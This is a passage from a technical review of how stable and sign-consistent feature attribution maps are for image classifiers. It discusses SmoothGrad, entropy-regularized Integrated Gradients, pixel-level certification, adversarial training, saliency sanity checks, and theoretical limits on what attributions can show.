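Shah and colleagues tested the signed ranking only on two datasets of small images. On CIFAR-10, signed gradients did better than absolute ones for an ordinary ResNet-18 when the copies kept less than half of the pixels. On Fashion-MNIST, the signed gradients of an ordinary network did no better than a random ranking. Signed gradients did better for adversarially trained networks than for ordinary ones on both datasets, although Shah and colleagues write in the introduction to the appendix that they fail for both kinds of network.

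The CIFAR-10 result suggests that the signs carry useful information even in colour photographs, where Smilkov and colleagues preferred absolute values for display. But the test assumes that a retrained network uses the same features as the original. *Rethinking explanation evaluation under the retraining scheme* also identifies a "Sign issue" as a key reason why tests based on retraining often contradict the theory behind the explainers.

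Gumpfer, Prim and colleagues proposed the same formula as an explainer in 2023 and called it SIGN. According to PyPI's *Extended variant of ZeNNit with SIGNed explanations*, the page for their software, SIGN reduces a bias that other explainers introduce. Unlike gradient times input, it doesn't give a pixel a larger attribution just because its value is further from zero. The table extends the earlier example of a red value with a gradient of 2:

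| Red value | After subtraction | Gradient times input | SIGN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.300 | −0.185 | −0.37 | −2 |
| 0.484 | −0.001 | −0.002 | −2 |
| 0.486 | +0.001 | +0.002 | +2 |
| 0.900 | +0.415 | +0.83 | +2 |

SIGN changes the size of gradient-times-input attributions but keeps the sign of every nonzero one, so the two methods have the same sign consistency when they score the same channels. Its signs still depend on the choice of zero point. Near that point, SIGN is less stable than gradient times input, because moving a red value from 0.484 to 0.486 can change its attribution from −2 to +2.

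The software also combines SIGN with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score backwards through the network one layer at a time. It uses SIGN only at the final step, where the score reaches the pixels. The researchers' code on GitHub tests the method on VGG-16 networks trained on ImageNet and on Places365, a collection of scene images.

### A separate output layer for signed maps

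Oh and Noh (2025) argue in *Beyond Softmax* that softmax makes it impossible to tell supporting features from opposing ones in class activation maps. Like Grad-CAM maps, class activation maps are weighted sums of the grids in the last convolutional layer.

The argument is the same as Srinivas and Fleuret's, applied to the weights of the last layer. Subtracting 3 from a fur feature's weight for every class wouldn't change any probability, but a weight of +2 for "tabby" would become −1, and the map would show the fur as evidence against "tabby". Oh and Noh call this sign collapse, but they don't measure how often ordinary training produces misleading signs.

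They solve this by adding a second output layer that makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each class. It turns each logit $z$ into a probability with the sigmoid function, $1/(1 + e^{-z})$, which doesn't depend on the other classes. Lowering the logit for "tabby" now lowers the probability of "tabby", so a negative weight clearly means evidence against that class. The rest of the network stays unchanged, and the original softmax layer still makes the prediction.

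A disadvantage is that the signs describe the new layer, not the one that made the prediction, and the two layers could use the same features differently.

Oh and Noh's ImageNet experiments measure only whether the maps locate the object. The table shows the percentage of photographs in which a box around the highlighted region matched the object's true box well enough:

| Network and method | Softmax | Sigmoid, signed weights | Sigmoid, negative weights set to zero |
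|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, class activation map | 59.5 | 53.9 | 59.6 |
| VGG-16, Grad-CAM | 49.0 | 56.9 | 59.4 |
| ResNet-50, class activation map | 60.8 | 50.2 | 62.7 |
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 55.3 | 54.6 | 53.6 |

With signed weights, the sigmoid layer did worse than softmax in three of the four cases. The final method sets negative weights to zero, which removes the signs that the new layer was supposed to restore. The comparison doesn't include a softmax version with the same cut-off, so some of the improvement may come from the cut-off rather than the sigmoid. Locating the object is also a poor test of negative signs, since part of the object can correctly count against the class.

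### Estimating how many signs survive

None of these studies counts how many pixels keep their sign when someone adds noise to an ImageNet photograph or retrains the classifier. Neither do the stability studies described earlier. A rank correlation $\rho$ allows a rough estimate of sign agreement if half the attributions in each map are positive and the ranks are related as they would be in a joint normal distribution:

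$$\text{sign agreement} \approx \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\left(2\sin\frac{\pi\rho}{6}\right)$$

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar report an average correlation of 0.21 for Integrated Gradients, which corresponds to a sign agreement of about 57%, compared with 50% by chance. That average is doubtful, as explained earlier, and it includes rotated photographs, so the figure for noise alone could be higher. For comparison, Yeh and colleagues found correlations of 0.10 to 0.18 after randomising a network's final layer, which correspond to sign agreements of 53% to 56%.

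Comparing ERIG with SERIG also suggests that many signs change under noise. Both explainers use the same shares, so SERIG's extra instability must come from the signs of the gradients. In the worst of 50 noisy copies, SERIG's relative change was between 10 and 42, while the value for two unrelated maps of equal length would be roughly 12 to 24. These signs are from individual path steps, however, and another explainer's final attributions could be steadier.

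The ImageNet results don't support even a rough estimate of how often attributions change sign after retraining, because Fel and colleagues' published scores can't be converted into correlations. For altered images, FASS could easily be extended to count sign changes directly, since it already computes the signed Integrated Gradients maps needed.

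## Methods and guarantees for more stable attributions

The simplest way to steady an attribution is to average it. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the photograph, so the random parts partly cancel. Suppose, as before, that a pixel's gradient follows a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, this time across the copies. The average over $n$ independent copies has the same sign as $m$ with probability

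$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{n}\,\frac{|m|}{s}\right)$$

If the standard deviation is five times the mean, so that $|m|/s$ is 0.2, a single copy is barely better than a coin toss:

| Noisy copies | Average has the right sign | Two runs agree on the sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 51% |
| 10 | 74% | 61% |
| 50 | 92% | 86% |
| 200 | 99.8% | 99.5% |

The right sign here is the sign of the average gradient over all possible noisy copies, which may differ from the sign of the gradient at the photograph. With enough copies, SmoothGrad explains the smoothed classifier described earlier, not the original. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* notes that smoothing also limits how fast the gradient can change. The limit is proportional to $L/\sigma$, where $L$ is the fastest rate at which the original score can change and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. Doubling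 $\sigma$ halves the limit but makes the smoothed classifier less like the original.

Smoothing doesn't always make signs reliable. In the earlier $|a - b|$ example, the gradient at (0.501, 0.500) is (+1, −1). With noise of 0.1, the smoothed gradient is about (+0.006, −0.006), because almost half the noisy copies have the opposite gradient. An average of 50 copies would have the right sign only slightly more than half the time, and reaching 98% would take over 100,000 copies. Even then, as with softplus, the signs flip when the other pixel becomes brighter.

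Averaging over noisy copies also works with Integrated Gradients. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients* compares one map computed with 200 path steps with an average of ten noisy maps that use 20 steps each:

| Network | Max-sensitivity, one map | Max-sensitivity, average | Relative change, one map | Relative change, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 0.69 | 0.28 | 30 | 141 |
| EfficientNet | 0.35 | 0.22 | 19 | 23 |
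| MobileNetV4 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 23 | 26 |
| ViT-Base | 0.47 | 0.27 | 21 | 18 |
| EVA-02 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 134 | 21 |
| DeiT3 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 42 | 31 |

Max-sensitivity fell on all six networks, but relative change rose on three of them. Averaging cancels part of each map, which makes the maps smaller in magnitude and so reduces their absolute changes. Ten copies may also be too few to remove the sampling error, and the shorter paths make each map less accurate.

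### Averaging over networks

Averaging over retrained networks works the same way. Black and colleagues found that it made gradients more consistent on datasets other than ImageNet. The table above also applies if $s$ is the variation between networks. With a ratio of 0.2, you would have to train 50 ImageNet classifiers to get a pixel's sign right 92% of the time.

For the plain gradient, and for Integrated Gradients with a fixed baseline, the average of the networks' maps is exactly the map of their average score. The average map therefore explains an ensemble that predicts by averaging the networks' scores. This isn't true of Grad-CAM, because it sets negative values in each map to zero before the maps are averaged.

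An ensemble's map can be a poor explanation of any single network. If a pixel has a weight of +3 in one network and −1 in two others, its average weight is +0.33, although it counts against the class in two of the three networks. Likewise, in the earlier fire engine example, the average map would highlight both the colour and the ladder, but neither network uses both. These maps are correct explanations when the ensemble makes the predictions, but not when a single network does.

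### Entropy-regularised weights

ERIG, the explainer from *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients*, moves from the baseline to the photograph in steps and divides each step's change in score among the inputs, using positive shares $w_i$ that add up to 1. It doesn't need noisy copies or extra networks.

To choose the shares, ERIG makes them as even as possible while still favouring inputs with large gradients $g_i$. The measure of evenness is entropy:

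$$\text{maximise } -\sum_i w_i \ln w_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i w_i = 1,\quad \sum_i w_i g_i^2 \ge \gamma$$

The second condition keeps the weighted average of the squared gradients above some threshold $\gamma$. Adding a multiplier $\alpha$ for the first condition and $\lambda$ for the second, and setting the derivative for each share to zero, gives

$$\ln w_i = \alpha - 1 + \lambda g_i^2$$

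Each share is therefore proportional to $e^{\lambda g_i^2}$. Dividing by the total makes the shares add up to 1:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{g_i^2/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{g_j^2/\tau}}$$

This is a softmax over the squared gradients, with a temperature $\tau = 1/\lambda$. In practice the user sets $\tau$ directly instead of choosing $\gamma$. On the two-pixel classifier $2a - 3b$, the squared gradients are 4 and 9, and the temperature has this effect:

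| Temperature | Share of $a$ | Share of $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00005 | 0.99995 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

At a very high temperature, every input gets an equal share, so the map becomes uniform. The paper uses $\tau = 3$ because faithfulness and overlap with the object were near their best at that value.

#### The bound on changes in the map

When someone alters the photograph slightly, an ERIG attribution can change for two reasons. The score may change differently along the path, or the shares may change. If $\dot S$ is the rate at which the score changes along the path, and $\Delta$ marks the effect of the alteration, then

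$$\Delta\phi_i \approx \int_0^1 \big(w_i\,\Delta\dot S + \Delta w_i\,\dot S\big)\,dt$$

The first term is the model response and the second is the weight variation. For an alteration of length $\|\eta\|$, the paper proves these limits on the two terms, ignoring smaller corrections:

$$\text{model response} \le \left(L + \tfrac{1}{2}L_g D\right)\|\eta\| \qquad \text{weight variation} \le \frac{L^2 L_g D}{2\tau}\,\|\eta\|$$

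Here $L$ is the fastest rate at which the score can change, $L_g$ is the fastest rate at which the gradient can change, and $D$ is the distance from the baseline to the photograph. The second limit depends on the softmax temperature $\tau$. The softmax shares change by at most $1/(2\tau)$ times the change in the squared gradients, so doubling the temperature halves the limit on the weight variation.

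The bound explains the temperature's effect, but it can't certify the attribution map of a real photograph because nobody can compute $L$ and $L_g$ exactly for a deep network. For ReLU networks, $L_g$ is infinite, so the paper applies the theorem to a smoothed version of the network.

The model response depends on the temperature, although the limit on it does not. If the score changes by 1 and the whole change is assigned to one input, the change in the map has a Euclidean length of 1. If the change is split equally among all 150,528 inputs, the length is 1/388. A higher temperature can therefore reduce the absolute change in the map just by spreading it over more inputs.

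#### How much more stable the maps are

The table shows how many times more stable ERIG was than the next-best explainer under random alterations. That explainer was IDGI on max-sensitivity and Blur Integrated Gradients on relative change.

| Network | Gain on max-sensitivity | Gain on relative change |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 116 | 11.7 |
| EfficientNet | 60 | 5.0 |
| MobileNetV4 | 51 | 4.5 |
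| ViT-Base | 31 | 1.4 |
| EVA-02 | 79 | 7.3 |
| DeiT3 | 200 | 12.7 |

Much of ERIG's gain on max-sensitivity comes from scale, as with the other methods discussed earlier. IDGI gives a few inputs very large attributions, while ERIG spreads the same change in score over many inputs. The 47-fold average improvement claimed in the abstract includes max-sensitivity and the local Lipschitz estimate, which both depend on scale. On a ViT-B trained for Oxford-IIIT Pet, ERIG had the worst relative change of all six explainers.

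Even relative change may overstate ERIG's stability, because it doesn't account for a constant that all the attributions share. Suppose a map changes from (1.00, 1.01) to (1.01, 1.00). The relative difference is only 1%, but the two maps look opposite once software stretches the colours between the smallest and largest values.

ERIG's ImageNet maps are probably close to uniform. The attributions in each map add up to the change in score, so if the score rises by 0.5, the average pixel gets about 0.00001. The paper's noise estimate for ResNet101 implies that the random variation between neighbouring pixels is about 2,500 times smaller than this average. Broad differences between regions could be larger, because the estimate covers only fine-grained variation.

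If the map were uniform, its relative change would depend only on the change in the total score, so a good result would not show which pixels mattered. ERIG's order of pixels does carry information, because ERIG scores about as well as IDGI on the insertion and deletion tests, which use only that order. A rank correlation between the maps before and after an alteration would show whether the order is stable, but the paper doesn't report one.

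Two other experiments show that ERIG's stability depends on its temperature schedule and baseline. In one, the temperature fell from $10^{10}$ at the baseline to $10^{-10}$ at the photograph, so the last steps gave almost everything to the input with the largest gradient. Relative change rose to between 50 and 105, worse than ordinary Integrated Gradients on five of the six networks. In the other, replacing the black baseline with a randomly coloured one raised relative change on ResNet101 from about 1 to 90 but made almost no difference on EVA-02.

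ERIG's advantage in speed is clearer. Each ERIG step took about 25% longer than a step of ordinary Integrated Gradients, while a step of Blur Integrated Gradients took about 6 times as long and a step of Guided Integrated Gradients about 20 times.

### Certifying individual pixels

A stability test can miss the worst alteration, but a certificate covers every alteration within some distance. Earlier certificates for attributions bounded a single similarity score for the whole map. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify each pixel separately, for any explainer. Their procedure treats the map as a segmentation, which is a division of the image into labelled regions:

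1. Make 100 copies of the photograph with Gaussian noise, using a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.15.
2. Compute the attribution map of each copy.
3. In each map, label the top $K$% of pixels 1 and the rest 0.
4. For each pixel, count how often each label occurs across the 100 maps.
5. Certify a label if its true probability is above 75% with high statistical confidence. Otherwise leave the pixel undecided.

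The certificate works because a small shift of the photograph moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly. If a label has probability $p$ at the original photograph, then at a photograph a distance $d$ away its probability is at least

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

The label therefore stays in the majority as long as $d$ is below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p) = 0.15 \times 0.674 \approx 0.10$$

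This guarantee holds for every alteration of length up to 0.10, including any that an attacker designs. It applies to the majority label over noisy copies, not to the ordinary attribution map of the original photograph.

A radius of 0.10 is very small for an ImageNet photograph. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, it allows a change of one brightness step (1/255) in only about 650 of the 150,528 values. When Ghorbani and colleagues moved every value by 8 steps, the change had a length of about 12, so the certificates don't cover attacks of that size.

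#### ImageNet results

Anani and colleagues tested 12 explainers on five ImageNet networks, using 100 photographs that two of the networks classified with high confidence. For ResNet-18 maps at the input-pixel level, RISE had the most certified pixels, followed by layer-wise relevance propagation. The gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop had almost none.

RISE's masks start as grids of 6 by 6 cells, so its maps are coarse, and coarse maps tend to be more stable anyway. Certifying RISE also takes a lot of computation. Each map needs 6,000 masked images, so 100 maps of one photograph require 600,000 runs of the classifier.

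Computing the maps at the network's last spatial layer gave every method more certified pixels. At that layer, the gradient and Guided Backprop were among the most robust methods on the convolutional networks, but their maps were nearly constant grid patterns that located objects no better than chance. Deleting the certified pixels in these maps still sharply reduced the classifier's confidence. Anani and colleagues suggest that removing a grid of pixels disrupts the prediction even if those pixels contain no relevant evidence.

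The share of certified pixels can also be high by chance when $K$ is small. If an explainer drew a random map each time and $K$ were 10%, each pixel would get a 0 with 90% probability. With enough copies, the procedure would certify all the pixels as unimportant. At $K$ = 50%, random maps would leave them all undecided.

A stricter threshold gives a larger radius but needs more copies. At a threshold of 95%, none of the explainers had any certified pixels. With 100 copies, even a unanimous vote could not certify a pixel, because a label with a true probability of exactly 95% would win all 100 votes about 0.6% of the time, and the allowed error rate was only 0.1%.

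#### Whether the sign survives

Reducing the attribution map to two labels generally removes the attributions' signs. If four pixels have attributions of +3, +2, +1 and −4 and $K$ is 50%, the labels are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The third pixel supports the class and the fourth opposes it, but they get the same label. The labels match the signs only if exactly $K$% of the pixels have positive attributions.

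The theorem works for any labels, so the same procedure could certify signs by labelling each pixel plus or minus, though Anani and colleagues don't test this. A pixel whose mean attribution is 0.2 times its standard deviation, as in the SmoothGrad example, would stay undecided because its sign is right in only 58% of single copies. More copies would measure that 58% more precisely but wouldn't raise it. To reach 75%, the ratio would have to be at least 0.67.

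### Hard and soft stability

Some stability guarantees apply to the classifier's prediction rather than to the attribution map. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as a set of image patches shown to the classifier with all other patches blank. The explanation is hard-stable with radius $r$ if revealing any $r$ or fewer extra patches never changes the prediction.

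In one example, LIME selected patches from which a vision transformer recognised a loggerhead sea turtle. Revealing three more patches changed the prediction to "coral reef". The explanation was hard-stable only up to two added patches.

Checking hard stability directly is impractical because there are too many combinations of patches to test. Jin and colleagues divide each ImageNet image into 196 patches and select the top 49, which leaves 147 to add. There are about 11,000 ways to add up to two patches and about $10^{15}$ ways to add up to ten. Soft stability instead measures the stability rate, the share of these additions that leave the prediction unchanged.

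To estimate this rate, they draw random additions and count how many keep the prediction. For the estimate to be within $\varepsilon$ of the true rate with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the number of draws must be at least

$$N = \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

Estimating stability to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 738 draws, however many patches the photograph has. If the prediction stays the same in every draw, 59 draws are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that at most 5% of the additions change it. Jin and colleagues call this a certificate of hard stability, but it is weaker than their definition, which allows no exceptions.

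The ImageNet test used 2,000 photographs. LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than Integrated Gradients and another gradient-based method, and all four had higher rates than a random selection of patches.

These rates don't show whether the map would stay the same if someone altered the photograph and ran the explainer again. They relate indirectly to sign, because an explanation has a low stability rate if the patches it leaves out contain strong evidence against the predicted class, as the coral patches in the turtle photograph probably did. But the method keeps only the set of selected patches, so it can't test the signs of individual attributions.

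#### Smoothing by hiding patches

An older method for certifying hard stability averages the classifier's predictions over random selections of patches, keeping each patch with probability $\lambda$. It can guarantee a radius of at most $1/(2\lambda)$, which is one patch at $\lambda = 0.5$ and two at $\lambda = 0.25$. The guarantee applies only to this smoothed classifier, which becomes less accurate as $\lambda$ falls.

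Jin and colleagues don't need smoothing for their estimates, but they found that mild smoothing, with $\lambda$ at 0.5 or more, generally raised the stability rate, especially for ResNets. They also prove that smoothing raises a lower bound on the rate. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the gap between the bound and 1 halves, so a bound of 0.6 becomes 0.8. This assumes that the distance to the decision boundary stays the same, but smoothing can also shrink that distance.

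### Training a more robust classifier

Adversarial training changes the classifier itself. At each training step, the software looks for a small alteration $\delta$ that increases the loss, which measures the classifier's error, and then trains the network on the altered image. For alterations of length up to a small $\epsilon$, the worst loss is approximately

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \text{loss}(x + \delta) \approx \text{loss}(x) + \epsilon\,\|\nabla\,\text{loss}(x)\|$$

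The training therefore penalises large gradients. A smaller gradient scores better on a measure that depends on scale, even if its direction changes just as much.

Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022), in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, compared ordinary and robust versions of five ImageNet networks:

| Network | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, robust | Accuracy under attack, ordinary | Accuracy under attack, robust |
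|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.6% | 39.8% | 0.2% | 22.3% |
| GoogLeNet | 69.8% | 50.9% | 0.1% | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 56.3% | 0.4% | 36.1% |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 66.1% | 0.5% | 41.8% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 71.9% | 50.4% | 0.0% | 29.7% |

Robust training lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 11 to 21 percentage points, but it made the gradient-based maps less noisy and significantly better at locating the main object. For methods related to Grad-CAM and methods that hide parts of the photograph, Nourelahi and colleagues found no significant difference in how well the maps located objects.

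Robust networks did better on the deletion test of faithfulness, but ordinary networks did better on the insertion test. Nourelahi and colleagues attribute this to the robust networks' lower confidence. On photographs that both versions of ResNet-50 classified correctly, the ordinary version had an average confidence of 0.89 and the robust version 0.56. Lower probabilities reduce the area under both curves, which improves the deletion score and worsens the insertion score even if the maps are equally good.

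These tests measure how well the maps locate objects and predict changes in the score, not how stable the maps are. In the stability results described earlier, robust training helped for some explainers and measures but not others.

A milder alternative, AdvProp, trains the network on both ordinary and adversarial photographs. Two AdvProp versions of ResNet-50 reached 77.0% and 77.3% accuracy, slightly above the ordinary network's. Their gradient maps tended to be less noisy than the ordinary network's but noisier than the fully robust network's.

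## Whether stability and sign consistency are grounds for trust

The case for trusting a stable attribution map runs roughly like this:

1. If a classifier's decision stays the same, a true explanation of it stays the same too.
2. When someone slightly altered the image, the decision and this map both stayed the same.
3. Therefore this map is a true explanation.

A stable attribution isn't necessarily trustworthy, even if all trustworthy attributions are stable. For example, an edge detector, which marks sharp changes of brightness in a photograph, returns almost the same map after the photograph is slightly altered. That map can't explain the classifier's decision, because the detector doesn't use the classifier.

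Stability can still be evidence for a map. How strong that evidence is depends on how often correct and incorrect maps are stable. Suppose a map has a 50% chance of being correct before anyone tests it. With some invented percentages, finding that the map is stable changes that chance as follows:

| Correct maps that are stable | Incorrect maps that are stable | Chance that a stable map is correct |
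|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 91% |
| 100% | 80% | 56% |
| 60% | 80% | 43% |

A good stability score is very weak evidence that a map is correct if most incorrect maps are stable too. It can even be evidence that the map is incorrect, if correct maps often have to change.

### Whether a true explanation has to stay the same

A correct map sometimes has to change even when the decision doesn't, because the computation behind the decision can shift. Agarwal and colleagues' small network, described earlier, kept its predictions for some points while its internal values moved close to those of the other class.

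Completeness also forces attributions to change somewhat when the image changes. In the two-pixel classifier $2a - 3b$, brightening the second pixel from 0.5 to 0.6 has to change its contribution from −1.5 to −1.8, although the classifier's weights are the same for every image. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a general proof by Srinivas and Fleuret that a complete explainer's attributions on a piecewise linear classifier can't depend on the weights alone.

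Another result, from Fokkema and colleagues, concerns explanations meant to show people how to change a decision. Suppose a classifier labels an image "tabby" if one pixel's brightness is below 0.3 or above 0.7. The classifier doesn't apply the label at 0.49 or 0.51, but the smallest change that would produce it is to darken the pixel at 0.49 and to brighten it at 0.51. An explainer whose attributions change continuously can't jump from negative to positive, so somewhere in between it must give an attribution of zero, which doesn't indicate which way to change the pixel.

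Retraining creates a similar conflict, because two equally accurate networks can use different features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) presents a computer-checked proof that a full ranking of correlated features can't be both faithful and stable. The theorem is meant to apply to any kind of model, but the cases the paper works through are boosted trees, random forests and Lasso (a type of linear regression).

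Someone could repair the premise by requiring the computation to stay the same as well as the decision. That version is hard to dispute but not very useful, because to apply it the user would already have to know how the classifier reached its decision, which is what the map was supposed to show.

### Maps that barely change when the weights are random

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether attribution maps depend on what a network has learned. If a method gives the same map for a trained network and a random one, the map can't be explaining anything the network learned. They replaced the learned weights of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, with random ones in 17 stages, starting at the output and working down to the input. At each stage they compared the new map of a photograph with the trained network's map of it.

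Guided Backprop's maps barely changed, even when all the network's weights were random. The same was true of Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backprop's map by Grad-CAM's. The maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM did change.

For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird was still visible in the absolute maps after several stages of randomization. When signs were kept, however, the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Yeh and colleagues found a similar gap between signed and absolute maps in their ResNet-50 experiment, described earlier.

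Both methods multiply by the image, which explains the gap. Suppose 20% of the pixels in a picture of a digit are white (1) and the rest are black (0). If we multiply this picture by two unrelated sets of normally distributed random gradients, the two signed maps have a correlation of 0. The absolute maps have a correlation of 0.58, because both are zero wherever the picture is black.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, using only MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, not ImageNet. The networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backprop still gave positive attributions to most of the digit, so its map would have looked plausible even though the network had learned nothing about digits.

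#### The dispute over the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images can decide whether an explainer passes a sanity check. An ImageNet photograph usually has one object in the centre. A random network may respond to that object because nothing else stands out, and a trained network may respond to it because it is the right answer. The two maps would then match even if the explainer were good.

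To separate these cases, they placed two small ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a ResNet-18 to classify only the one from a certain group of classes. In their examples, Guided Backprop highlighted just the espresso for the trained network and both pictures for a random one, so it passes the test on this task. The evidence is only a handful of example maps, but they show that Guided Backprop's output can depend on what a network has learned.

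Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, make two other objections. One is that noise scores well on the test, because the best result goes to explainers whose maps change as much as possible when the weights change, and pure noise differs every time. With the SSIM formula from earlier, two unrelated noise maps with the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.2 score about 0.01, which is close to a perfect result on this test.

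Binder and colleagues also object that random weights don't erase the whole computation. When they randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the logits stayed strongly correlated with the original ones because the skip connections carried the signal past that layer. A faithful map should therefore stay partly the same. Strong signals from the untouched lower layers also tend to dominate after passing through random weights. Their theorem covers two equal-sized groups of units, one at least ten times as active as the other. If the more active group's total contribution through random weights is positive, the other group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more.

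They conclude that the test is useful as a yes-or-no check but not for ranking explainers. They also mention a reply by Sundararajan and Taly, who found that Integrated Gradients passes if the signs are kept. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) agrees, and finds that every tested explainer that leaves the gradients unmodified is sensitive to random weights. It adds that random weights may make the network less smooth and its gradients noisier, so part of this sensitivity could come from the noise that Binder and colleagues warn about.

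Despite these objections, stability is not evidence that a map is correct. A map that never changes does best on a stability test, and noise does best on the random-weights test, so it makes sense to run both. But an explainer could pass both tests without explaining anything. For example, it could use a network's weights to seed a random pattern and return that pattern for every photograph. Its maps would stay the same when the image changes and change completely when the weights change, but they would contain no information about any decision.

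### Consistent signs and shared bias

A sign that stays the same across many runs is probably not the result of noise. It could still be the result of a bias that all the runs share. If $t$ is the effect the user wants to know about, $b$ is the shared bias and $\varepsilon_r$ is the noise in run $r$, the attribution is

$$\phi_r = t + b + \varepsilon_r$$

Suppose a pixel's effect is +0.2, the bias is −0.6 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The average attribution is then −0.4, four standard deviations below zero, so practically every run will give the pixel a negative sign when the correct sign is positive.

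The choice of baseline can cause such a bias, as with the mid-grey pixel whose attribution was positive against a black baseline and negative against a white one. Preprocessing can also cause it, as when subtracting the average red value reversed a sign.

The architecture can also impose a pattern on attribution maps. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single 3 by 3 filter, a ReLU and a sum. The gradient at each pixel depends only on which of the nine nearby units are active. In a uniform area, the nine are either all active or all inactive, so edges stand out whatever the filter's weights are. Two networks that share this structure may therefore produce similar maps without having learned anything similar.

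The random-weights test is a partial check on signs. Random weights completely changed the signed maps of Integrated Gradients, so the photograph alone can't account for signs that agree between two trained networks. But the test can't detect a bad baseline, because the sign of an attribution depends on both the gradient and the baseline, and random weights scramble the signs even if the baseline is unsuitable for the question.

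The only way to find a shared bias is to change what the runs share. Sarpong and Commey list five choices behind an attribution: what it means for a pixel to be absent, the baseline, the path, the kind of alteration, and the rule for passing a score back through the network. If a researcher keeps all five fixed, sign consistency doesn't test any of them. Changing the architecture can matter just as much. Re Depaolini and Hasson found that their maps agreed only weakly between architectures, and concluded that such maps are weak evidence about how people judge an image's authenticity.

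### Why a plus doesn't mean that more of a pixel raises the score

Increasing a pixel with a positive attribution can lower the score, as the $3x - x^2$ example showed, although many people read a positive attribution as "more of this pixel raises the score". The theorem from Bilodeau and colleagues mentioned with that example applies to any image. They prove it by constructing pairs of classifiers that behave differently near the image but get the same attribution.

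For example, these two classifiers depend on one pixel, which has a brightness of 0.5:

| Classifier | Score at 0 | Score at 0.4 | Score at 0.5 | Score at 0.6 | Integrated Gradients, black baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 | +1.0 |
| B | 0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | +1.0 |

As the pixel brightens, A's score rises steadily, while B's rises until the pixel reaches 0.4 and then falls. Brightening the pixel further would raise A's score and lower B's, but completeness requires the pixel to have the same attribution for both.

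The positive attribution for classifier B is also very stable. If the brightness changes from 0.5 to 0.49 or 0.51, the attribution changes only to +1.02 or +0.98. It would keep its sign in every run and still mislead anyone who used it to decide which way to change the pixel.

The theorem covers any two kinds of local behaviour, not just "rising" and "falling". For those two, take any rule that guesses from the attribution. Let specificity be its worst-case chance of being right about a rising classifier, and sensitivity its worst-case chance of being right about a falling one. Then

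$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

Tossing a coin already gives 0.5 + 0.5. The theorem has these conditions:

- The explainer is complete and handles sums of separate effects consistently, like Integrated Gradients and SHAP.
- The pixel can take any value in a small range around its current one, and the baseline (or at least part of it, if there are several baselines) lies outside the range that the question is about.
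- The family of possible classifiers is rich enough to include functions that behave in either way near the image and are made of straight pieces elsewhere. Large enough ReLU networks satisfy this.

Plain gradients aren't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover them. The gradient does show whether the score is sensitive to a sufficiently small change in a pixel.

Trained classifiers might not reach this worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of several datasets, moved single features up and down by as much as 10% of their range, and checked whether attributions predicted the direction of the change in output. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients, SHAP, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME all did about as well as random guessing. The last three sometimes did much better on tabular data.

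These image results are weaker evidence against an ImageNet map than they may seem, because the tests used ten randomly sampled pixels per image, and many of those probably had almost no effect on the output. A user is more likely to care about a whole region, whose effect would be easier to measure.

### Asking the classifier a narrower question

A user who can say exactly what they want to know can often find out by running the classifier on altered images, so Bilodeau and colleagues don't conclude that explanation is impossible.

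Suppose the question is whether a feature has any effect within a range of length $\delta$. Either the score stays at zero throughout, or it reaches at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere. If the score can't change by more than $L$ per unit, it can't return to zero immediately on either side of that point. Testing $n$ random values in the range then finds the effect with probability

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

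and never reports an effect that doesn't exist. With $L = 1$, a range of 0.05 and an effect of 0.01, each try succeeds with probability 0.4, so five tries find the effect 92% of the time.

The number of classifier runs needed rises steeply if several features can vary independently. For ten pixels, such as those under a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues put the number at roughly 20,000. Covering all 150,528 inputs of an ImageNet photograph is infeasible. But a user who asks what happens when a particular patch is blurred needs only two runs, one with the blur and one without.

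The answer is correct only for the perturbation tested. Blurring a patch may lower the score even if painting it grey would not. The formula's guarantee also depends on $L$, which is unknown, and ERIG's bound could not certify real maps for the same reason.

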